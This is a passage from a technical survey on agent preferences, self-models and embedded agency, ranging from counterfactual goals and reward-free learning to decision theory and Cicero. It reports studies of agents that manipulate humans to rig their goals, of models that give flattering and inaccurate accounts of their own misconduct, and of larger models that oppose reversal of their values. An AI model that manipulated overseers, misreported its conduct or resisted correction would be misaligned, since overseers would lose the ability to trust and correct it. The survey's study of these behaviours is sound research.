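The remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose is to fix the goal by asking what the process would have produced if the agent had followed a set default policy π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

They compare this to a goal in an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now can write an easy one itself. If its goal is instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message achieves nothing. A robot that had to do whatever Ana asked for at the end of the day might talk her into asking for very little. A robot with the counterfactual goal would try to do what she would have asked for if it had kept quiet.

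The experiment uses a small grid with money one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. The table shows what the agents learned to do and how much reward they received.

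| Expected answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward judged by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
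| The parents agree | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say, but its goal doesn't become banking until it hears her say it. It therefore makes a pointless trip, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because the money still counts for half until it asks.

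The result in the third row depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as the authority. The ordinary agent loses there because it asks the nearer parent, which would have been correct if the experimenters had chosen the father. The second row is stronger evidence because the parents agree and the agent still ends up with the wrong career.

The remedy also has practical drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out manipulation, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking. They would also lose an easy way to correct their mistakes later.

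### Preferences formed by experience

An agent can also acquire preferences without anyone having supplied a goal or a reward. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, describe a method called Pepper that does this by counting. The agent first learns a world model of the same type as Dreamer's, which the experimenters then freeze. It has a count dᵢ for each possible state i, and all the counts start at 1. After each episode it updates them and turns them into preferences:

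- new count: dᵢ ← dᵢ + α · (visits to state i)
- preference: pᵢ = dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ

The learning rate α sets how quickly preferences form. Suppose a robot can be at the cupboard, the dishwasher or the table, and α is 1. It starts with a count of 1 for each place, so its preference for each is one third. If it then spends eight steps at the cupboard and one at each of the other places, the counts become 9, 2 and 2, and its preference for the cupboard rises to 0.69.

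When the agent plans, it looks both for actions that lead to preferred states and for actions that will teach it about the world. Sajid and colleagues studied the balance between the two in FrozenLake, a grid of frozen tiles, holes and goals, after removing its usual rewards. When the map never changed, the agents settled into a small area and became more and more confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, their preferences remained spread out and they explored most widely. When it changed at every step, they came to prefer two locations and went straight to one of them without exploring, whatever the map looked like.

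In a three-dimensional room whose floor tiles kept changing, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. The walls were always there, so the counts for seeing them grew quickly. An agent that started next to a wall often stayed there.

The only facts about a Pepper agent's preferences are its counts, which record where it has been. If it had started elsewhere, it would have ended up with other preferences, and neither set would be an error. It would therefore be odd to say that these agents discovered that they liked grey walls, since discovery requires something to be right or wrong about. Ana, who tries out mugs in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' example, can discover her preferences because she enjoys some mugs more than others and her early choices can be mistaken.

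Sajid and colleagues describe an adaptive agent as one that learns the preferences that best reflect its environment. This gives some support to the idea that agents discover their preferences, since an agent can learn which states it can reliably reach. But to turn that knowledge about the world into a preference, the agent also needs the rule that what is familiar is good, and the designers supplied that rule.

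This kind of learning is riggable by the definition above, since the preferences an agent can expect to have depend on where it goes. Pepper agents don't exploit this deliberately, because they plan with their present preferences and update them only when the episode is over. But they do reinforce their preferences, because visiting a place makes an agent prefer it, which leads to more visits. In another experiment, agents kept exploring when the experimenters removed their accumulated counts.

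Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, a designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do, and they advise against using Pepper for applications such as self-driving cars. A kitchen robot trained this way might learn to prefer facing the cupboard door over doing kitchen work.

### Choices that models have to carry out

Training gives a language model tendencies before anyone asks about them. Researchers measure these tendencies through stated preferences, which are what the model says it prefers, and revealed preferences, which are what it chooses when it has to carry out the choice.

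Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected stated preferences from 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen to fit the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

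Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mug's average utility is 1 higher than the glass's and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the mug 84% of the time.

Such a formula fitted the answers of more capable models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. These models also chose the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The fitted utilities sometimes conflicted with what a model would say directly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than in others, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this if asked.

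None of these models had to face the outcomes they picked. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models from ten companies to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a list of items and one twice as long, then worked through the list it had chosen. Some lists were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words or writing Roman numerals. Others were creative and involved writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms.

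Most models chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both kinds of list required the same amount of text. This gap grew with general capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation was 0.83. Among the nine that didn't reason first, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and argue that no company would have trained for it, since people want AI to do their tedious work. But the models may be avoiding errors instead, which would produce much the same pattern. The tedious tasks have right answers and the creative ones don't, so a longer tedious list gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

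In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The effect was about 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions were designed to elicit the sort of text that models write when they can write anything. An AI annotator labelled the essays they wrote under that freedom "contemplative" 84% of the time.

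More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend came from weaker models that favoured an option because it was listed first or second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. In a third experiment, on professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which is not significant. The evidence that coherence rises with capability is therefore good for questions but weak for professional tasks.

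Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another. People in such experiments care about the outcome because they get money or have to do the work, but nobody knows whether a long list of temperatures is any burden to a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94% of further choices. But when they tried to use the preferences to get better work out of the models, they found no reliable effect.

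### How the question changes the answer

If models' stated preferences matched their choices, we could learn their preferences by asking. Comparing *Utility Engineering* with *AI Revealed Preferences* can't show whether they match, because the two papers used different models and options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared stated preferences with choices directly in 24 models. They asked each model to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They then derived a second ranking from the model's decisions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

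The result depended on whether the models could decline to choose. When they had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the two varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions only, agreement rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. The models gave these answers at least 48% of the time, and the remaining comparisons were probably the ones where they had a firm preference. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, and some models gave so many that little was left to rank.

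A gap between a model's stated ranking and the ranking implied by its decisions may mean that the model misdescribes its preferences, or that it has no settled preference and the experiment forced it to express one. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its decisions match that ranking, and the Claude models' decisions moved further from it. The dilemmas were also imaginary and the models never carried out their decisions, so the study compares abstract statements with statements about particular cases.

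*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may also appear inconsistent because it switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose a robot ranks mug over glass over bowl a third of the time, glass over bowl over mug another third, and bowl over mug over glass the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the robot prefers the mug to the glass, the glass to the bowl, and the bowl to the mug, each two times out of three.

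In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a more limited instability. They had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were averse to risk, and their rankings were mostly stable. But moving an option to another place in the list, or adding one that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This mattered mainly when two options were nearly equal. The experiment measured the models' attitude to risk but didn't ask them to describe it, so it doesn't show whether they could.

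A model's choices, like Ana's, can also mislead because of a false belief. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) therefore elicits a model's beliefs as well as its choices and calculates how much of its poor performance comes from each source.

### Reporting preferences acquired in training

To check whether a model describes its preferences correctly, an experimenter has to know those preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore created the preferences themselves. They invented 100 shoppers, such as a Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, so Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper but never showed the models the weights.

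The models learned to choose accordingly. The weights implied by their new choices correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each feature. The answers correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Before the training, the models' answers had almost no relation to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about shoppers can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

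Training on correct reports for half the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new shoppers whose preferences had not been trained into the models, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

One objection is that the models may be recalling stored facts. Training on Macbeth's choices could teach a model that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and the model could use this fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about him, without examining how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection, and they accept that the training may have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect.

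The improvement on new shoppers counts somewhat against this objection, because training hadn't stored those shoppers' weights in the models. But these preferences weren't random, so common sense could have helped the models guess them, and they may simply have learned to use the scale better. In a later experiment by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, models with accurate reports relied on similar trained weights for choosing and describing, but a stored fact used for both would produce the same overlap.

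Whether a correct report comes from introspection or a stored fact may not matter to a user. It matters more whether models are also accurate about tendencies that nobody deliberately gave them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules. Twelve model set-ups, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted how often they would do these things in various situations.

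| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the actual test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
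| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself thus predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general did. Similarity between models doesn't explain this, because most of the measurable variation in the tests of following rules over several steps was specific to each model. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

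Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed it, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. Other experiments had more favourable results. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites work in which the topics models said they liked often predicted what they chose in a virtual environment when the choice involved a sacrifice. Reports about simple likes may be more reliable than reports about misconduct, where a truthful answer reflects badly on the model and training discourages it.

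### Changing goals through reflection

A model's beliefs about itself can also change what it favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match good and bad words with their own names and those of rivals. Through an interface that didn't tell it which model it was, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of its answers, which is close to chance. This rose to 94% when the instructions said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they said it was Gemini, so the preference followed the identity the model was given.

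Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, considers a more deliberate kind of change. An AI agent that knew enough about itself could examine its goals, ask how it came to have them and decide that it doesn't endorse them, although researchers often assume that an agent's goal is fixed. For instance, a robot might notice that it always picks the light jobs and want to stop preferring them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that such desires about one's own desires are essential to being a person.

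An agent that could evaluate and change its own goals would be harder to align, because on reflection it might reject goals that seemed right in training. Ward adds that overly coercive control might itself give an agent a reason to reject its goals. He knew of no test of this ability in AI systems, and it was unclear whether any existing system had it. He also left open whether reasoning within a conversation could be enough or whether an agent would have to keep learning. The changes of opinion that Geng and colleagues measured after long debates don't show whether models have this ability, since a model can change its position on a moral dilemma without evaluating its own values.

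Some evidence suggests that models prefer to keep their current values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals when the preference was strong. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the models would resist retraining. The result also concerns changes that happen to a model, and an agent could object to those while accepting a change it had reached through its own reasoning.

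Reflection would uncover a goal rather than create one if the robot would reach the same conclusion whichever arguments it considered first, just as the child would get the same answer from either parent if they agreed. If the order affected its conclusion, a robot that chose its own reading could steer itself towards an easy goal, as the child does by asking its mother.

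## Agents that are part of the world they model

Even if a robot's world model, theory of mind and self-model are all good, it can't run them independently, because people also have models of the robot. Suppose Ben will leave the mug in the dishwasher only if he expects the robot to look there. To predict where the mug will be, the robot has to know what Ben expects it to do, which depends on what Ben thinks the robot expects of him. A correct model of Ben therefore contains a model of the robot, which contains a model of Ben, and so on without end.

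An interactive POMDP limits the nesting of agents' models of each other to a fixed level, so each agent assumes that the others think less deeply than it does. Two agents who assume this about each other can't both be right. An embedded agent instead treats itself and its choices as part of the world it predicts. "Embedded Agency" (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of this idea.

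### An agent outside its hypotheses

The best-known theory of an ideal agent leaves the agent out of its own picture. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. AIXI considers every program q that could be producing its observations o and rewards r. A universal computer U runs the program on the agent's actions:

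oₖrₖ … oₘrₘ = U(q, a₁ … aₘ)

Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program 10 bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times as much. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the remaining ones.

The program q takes the actions as input but doesn't produce them. An AIXI robot could consider detailed hypotheses about Ben and the dishwasher, but none would describe the process that chooses the robot's own actions. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, while AIXI itself is not, so the robot also couldn't represent a second AIXI robot in the kitchen. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) objected more broadly that theories of this kind ignore the constraints of the real world.

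### One model for the robot and everything else

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace AIXI's hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about whole universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. The agent keeps a weight w for each universe and averages their predictions. For a history h, an action a and a percept e, the mixture ρ gives two forecasts:

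- self-model: ρ(a | h) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)
- environment model: ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a)

The weights in the second line depend on a. When the agent acts, it raises the weight of universes in which it was likely to act that way, just as it would after an observation. Its own action can therefore change what it believes about everything else.

Suppose the robot meets a second robot at a narrow door, and each must decide at the same moment whether to wait. A careful robot waits 90% of the time and a hasty one 20%. The first robot doesn't know whether it is careful or hasty itself, but it suspects that they came from the same factory.

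| Our robot | The other robot | Weight before | Weight after our robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| careful | hasty | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| hasty | careful | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| hasty | hasty | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Before acting, our robot gives the other a 55% chance of waiting. This probability rises to 68% if our robot waits and falls to 39% if it pushes ahead. Waiting is evidence that our robot is careful, and therefore that the other one is too, but it doesn't cause the other robot to wait. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely our robot is to take each action, is 55%, as the martingale property requires.

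If all four weights had been 0.25, our robot's action would have told it nothing about the other. Meulemans and colleagues measure the difference by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its two parts, the agent's policy π and the environment ν:

S = log( w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) )

For two careful robots, this is log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or 0.68 bits. When S is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent whose hypotheses don't include itself.

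With positive values, an agent can use itself as a model of others. A robot that has never seen its twin deal with a spilled drink can predict what the twin will do by considering what it would do itself. Averaged over the universes the agent considers possible, linked beliefs about itself and others predict at least as well as separate ones, but they do worse in universes where the agents differ more than expected.

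Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity leads an agent to link its beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment, because a program for a world with two identical robots needs to describe the robot only once. They prove that a prior that gives shorter programs more weight always links the two to some extent, whichever programming language is used to measure length. The proof doesn't show that the link is strong in any particular environment.

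### Planning with a self-model

An agent that can predict its own actions doesn't have to plan its whole future. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, evaluates each action it could take now by assuming that it will afterwards do whatever its self-model predicts, then takes the best action. Once the self-model has learned to predict these one-step-ahead choices, looking one step beyond its predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead. In favourable cases this continues until the agent acts as though it planned without limit.

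Self-AIXI is still not fully an embedded agent, because it keeps one mixture for its own policy and another for the environment, and so learns only about itself from its own actions. The original proof that it learns to act optimally relied on an assumption that its proposers expected to hold in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved that expectation by constructing environments in which an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act optimally, even though one of its hypotheses is true.

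*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the argument by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. With probability τ it picks uniformly among its actions, and otherwise it picks the one it rates highest. With τ = 0.05 and five actions, it tries each at least 1% of the time, so it can discover when it has underestimated an action.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent can learn to predict its universe if it gives the true universe some weight from the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. Formally, there must be a constant C above zero such that, for every history h,

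ρ(h) ≥ C · ν(h)

where ν now stands for the true universe. If ν starts with a weight of one in a thousand, C can be 0.001. The total amount by which the agent's forecasts fall short of perfect ones, over its whole life, is then at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The universe doesn't have to stay the same for this to hold, so it can contain other agents that are still learning.

The condition is hard to meet when several agents learn about each other. Suppose two robots pass in a corridor every morning and collide unless both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Each assumes that the other keeps to the same side every morning. On the first morning, one goes left and the other goes right, so they collide. Each concludes that it should switch to the side the other chose, so on the second morning both switch and collide again. Each has now seen the other change sides, which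 its hypotheses ruled out.

If a designer adds "copies my last choice" to both lists, a robot whose partner may be about to copy it might do better to stay where it is for another day. Its best policy may then be something like "stay once, then adapt", which is missing from the other robot's list. Adding that policy changes the other robot's best response. The designer therefore needs two lists that each already contain the best policy for an agent using the other list.

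Enlarging the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem by itself. AIXI's list contains every computable environment, but none with a second AIXI in it. For an embedded agent, which hypothesis is true depends on the agent's prior, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which the agent derives from its prior.

### Reflective oracles

In theory, a reflective oracle provides lists that are complete. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer program can't. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the reflective kind in 2015. A program T that has access to the oracle can submit questions of this form:

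Is the probability that program T′, given input x, outputs 1 greater than p?

T′ may use the same oracle, and it may even be T itself. This seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program submits the question "Will I output 1 with a probability above one half?" and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are false.

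A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this case it flips a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can do this consistently for all programs at once.

An agent that uses the oracle to plan against all programs with oracle access is itself one of those programs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this to let AIXI-like agents make correct predictions about each other. For agents in an unfamiliar game, the paper adds Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it for a while. The agents then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known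 Games* (2025) extends this to every computable game. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there may be no way to tell when they have settled.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents and add an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the mixture ρ itself instead of about individual programs. In both versions, the oracle's answers already agree with each other at every level of "I predict that you predict that I predict", so the agents don't have to work through the levels one at a time. Meulemans and colleagues call this infinite-order theory of mind.

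Agents that predict each other correctly don't necessarily cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such agents may betray each other forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each predicting the other's betrayals, since constant mutual betrayal is also a Nash equilibrium.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the twin version, the players are copies of the same program and play only once.

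Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if I do, and q the probability that it cooperates if I don't. Cooperating is worth 3p on average. Defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, so cooperating is better when

3p > 1 + 4q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If p and q are equal, defecting is always worth more, because 3p can never exceed 1 + 4p. For cooperating to be worth more, the connection between the players has to be fairly strong. For example, if waiting counts as cooperating, the robot at the door had p = 0.68 and q = 0.39, so cooperating was worth 2.05 and defecting 2.55.

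Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies could come to cooperate without anyone telling them that they are copies. Their agents play many rounds but care only about the current one, so fear of retaliation plays no part. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. After some rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

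α / (α + (1 − α)m)

where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all those rounds. The payoffs here are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 otherwise, and cooperating is better once the probability of a copy exceeds one half. With α = 0.2, both agents start by defecting. If m falls to 0.2, the probability of a copy reaches 0.56. Both switch to cooperation in the same round and never go back. But if permanent defection is so common in the prior that m never falls below 0.3, the probability stays below one half and they defect forever.

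Cooperation doesn't prove that an agent reasons in this way. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary agent can also learn to cooperate with a copy of itself if it starts with the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. That agent falsely believes that its choice causes its copy's choice, but nothing it sees ever contradicts that belief.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

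Philosophers disagree about whether the twin should cooperate. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, so it uses p(e | a). Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it uses p(e | do(a)). This is the same distinction between observation and intervention as with the recordings of Ana. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly.

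Much of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents it as the model for all cases in which an action is evidence about more than its own effects. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

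The causal argument for defecting against a twin is similar. The twin's choice doesn't depend causally on mine, and defecting earns me more either way. If the twin cooperates, I get 5 instead of 3, and if it defects, I get 1 instead of 0. Causal theorists can accept that the twin will probably do what I do, but they deny that this is a reason to cooperate. An evidential theorist will answer that agents who reason this way get 1 point each against their copies, while agents who cooperate with their copies get 3.

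The smoking lesion problem is an awkward case for evidential reasoning, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses it as an example of causal theory doing better. Suppose smoking is harmless, but an inherited condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the condition, so evidential theory recommends that even people who enjoy smoking refrain, although this can't protect them from cancer. Similarly, a robot might insist on heavy jobs because robots with worn bearings tend to choose light ones, even though its choice can't repair its bearings. A common defence is that someone who already notices a craving learns nothing more about the condition from deciding to smoke. This defence works only if the condition affects the choice entirely through cravings that the person notices.

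Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential decision theory because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it suits current sequence models, which supply conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Causal decision theorists won't accept the first reason, since they deny that cooperation is rational here. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that do(a) describes an intervention from outside the universe, whereas an embedded agent's decision is an event within it. They conclude that treating the decision as an intervention discards correct information.

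Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, defends the opposite rule. He also uses a mixture over complete histories of actions and observations, but treats actions as "interventions, not evidence". This protects a robot from the self-delusions that recordings of Ana can cause, but it would also prevent the robot from using the action it is about to take as evidence about its twin.

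In both cases an action is correlated with a hidden fact, but for different reasons. Ana's choices reflected what she had seen, so the correlation should disappear when the robot chooses instead. The twins' choices agree because the same program produces both, and this remains true however long the program deliberates. A model that distinguished the two cases would avoid the dishwasher mistake without Ortega's rule. It wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute, since a causal theorist would still defect against a perfect copy.

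Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to keep the cooperation and avoid the smoking problem. It recommends the output that would have the best results if every instance of the agent's decision procedure gave it. But a deterministic program gives only one output, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of what would be true if it gave another. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving the agent uncertain about which program it is.

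### Actions the agent is sure not to take

An agent that reasons evidentially has trouble comparing its options when it already knows which one it will choose. Suppose a robot is certain that it and its twin will both cooperate. To check that cooperating is its best choice, it needs the probability that the twin cooperates given that the robot defects. The formula for this conditional probability divides by the probability that the robot defects, which is zero, so the result is undefined.

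One remedy is to start with a small doubt ε and let it shrink to zero. If the robot assigns probability ε to both robots defecting, then defecting implies that its twin defects too, so defecting earns 1 point and cooperating is better because it earns 3. But if the robot instead assigns probability ε to defecting while its twin cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and is the better choice. As ε shrinks, both assignments approach certainty that both robots will cooperate, but they lead to opposite choices.

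Meulemans and colleagues also require an agent to give every possible history some probability, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. This makes the calculation possible, but the answer may be arbitrary. If the random universe is the only one in which the robot defects, the robot expects its twin to cooperate half the time after a defection. Defecting is then worth 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation.

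### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Any agent can stay wrong about an action it never takes, like the robot that never tries the dishwasher door. Meulemans and colleagues point out that linked beliefs could make this problem worse. An embedded agent may treat any departure from its routine, even a harmless one, as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

They prove that when agents don't know their rewards in advance, this problem can arise in any environment and with any set of deterministic policies, however poor. There are always beliefs under which each agent considers its own policy the best available and never sees evidence against those beliefs. A grain of truth guarantees correct predictions about what an agent will see if it keeps following its current policy, but not that the policy is a good one.

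Agents could explore more, but random exploration can break things and is a poor way to test beliefs about a twin. Suppose two robots normally cooperate, but each explores by flipping its own coin to decide whether to defect. When one defects, it will usually see the other cooperate, because the coins are independent even if the robots' deliberate choices are not.

### From ideal to real agents

The ideal embedded agents are uncomputable, and they must consider programs that use an uncomputable oracle. Meulemans and colleagues accept that any practical version would probably lack a grain of truth and would have to approximate Bayes' rule. Nobody knows how much of the theory would still hold for such a version. The agents also have to share an oracle, which settles in advance much of what they need to agree on. The reflective universal inductor requires them to share a prior as well, whereas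 two robots from different makers would share neither an oracle nor a prior.

The twin problem may become practical for language models, since many agents run on copies of the same base model. A model that continues transcripts predicts both an agent's actions and its observations, as the mixture ρ does, and it returns an answer without an infinite regress. It could still predict its copies badly, and the self-prediction training that Binder and colleagues tried didn't reliably help with coordination.

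*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains agents that predict themselves and others jointly. A sequence model first learns from 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games, each 100 rounds long, between randomly generated players. It learns to predict both an agent's own moves and what the agent observes. To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate how the next 15 rounds might go, including its own moves. It then shifts the model's prediction of its next move towards moves that lead to higher rewards.

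Acting this way makes the old predictions outdated, because the agent no longer behaves like the players the model learned from. The experimenters therefore collect 20,000 new games in each phase, add them to the earlier ones and train a fresh model on all of them. Like Self-AIXI's self-model, the new model can learn that the agent plans ahead.

The paper's title attributes cooperation to "in-context co-player inference", which means working out what kind of player the other is from the game so far. But cooperation in a repeated game isn't evidence that an agent reasons evidentially. With 15 rounds of look-ahead, an agent can cooperate for a causal reason, because it expects the other player to reward cooperation or punish defection later. A sharper test would use a single round and compare how an agent plays against a copy of itself with how it plays against an unrelated agent that is just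 as likely to cooperate.

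## Systems that combine the parts

In the theory of embedded agents, a single predictor models an agent, the agents around it and their environment. Most systems built so far combine separate parts instead, and each of these systems leaves something out.

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all make their moves at once. Players often need support from each other's armies, but nothing forces them to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, an agent from Meta. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned to negotiate from 40,408 online games. During a turn, Cicero works as follows:

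1. A network trained on human games estimates what each player would usually do in this position, given that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. A planning program shifts these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player.
3. Cicero picks the moves of its own that should do best against the predicted ones.
4. From the moves a partner is likely to make, it picks those that would help Cicero most. The language model receives both sets of moves, which together form an "intent", and writes a message to match.
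5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would probably leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when time runs out.

The planning program works in rounds, and in each round it predicts a player's moves with a variant of the noisy-rationality formula:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

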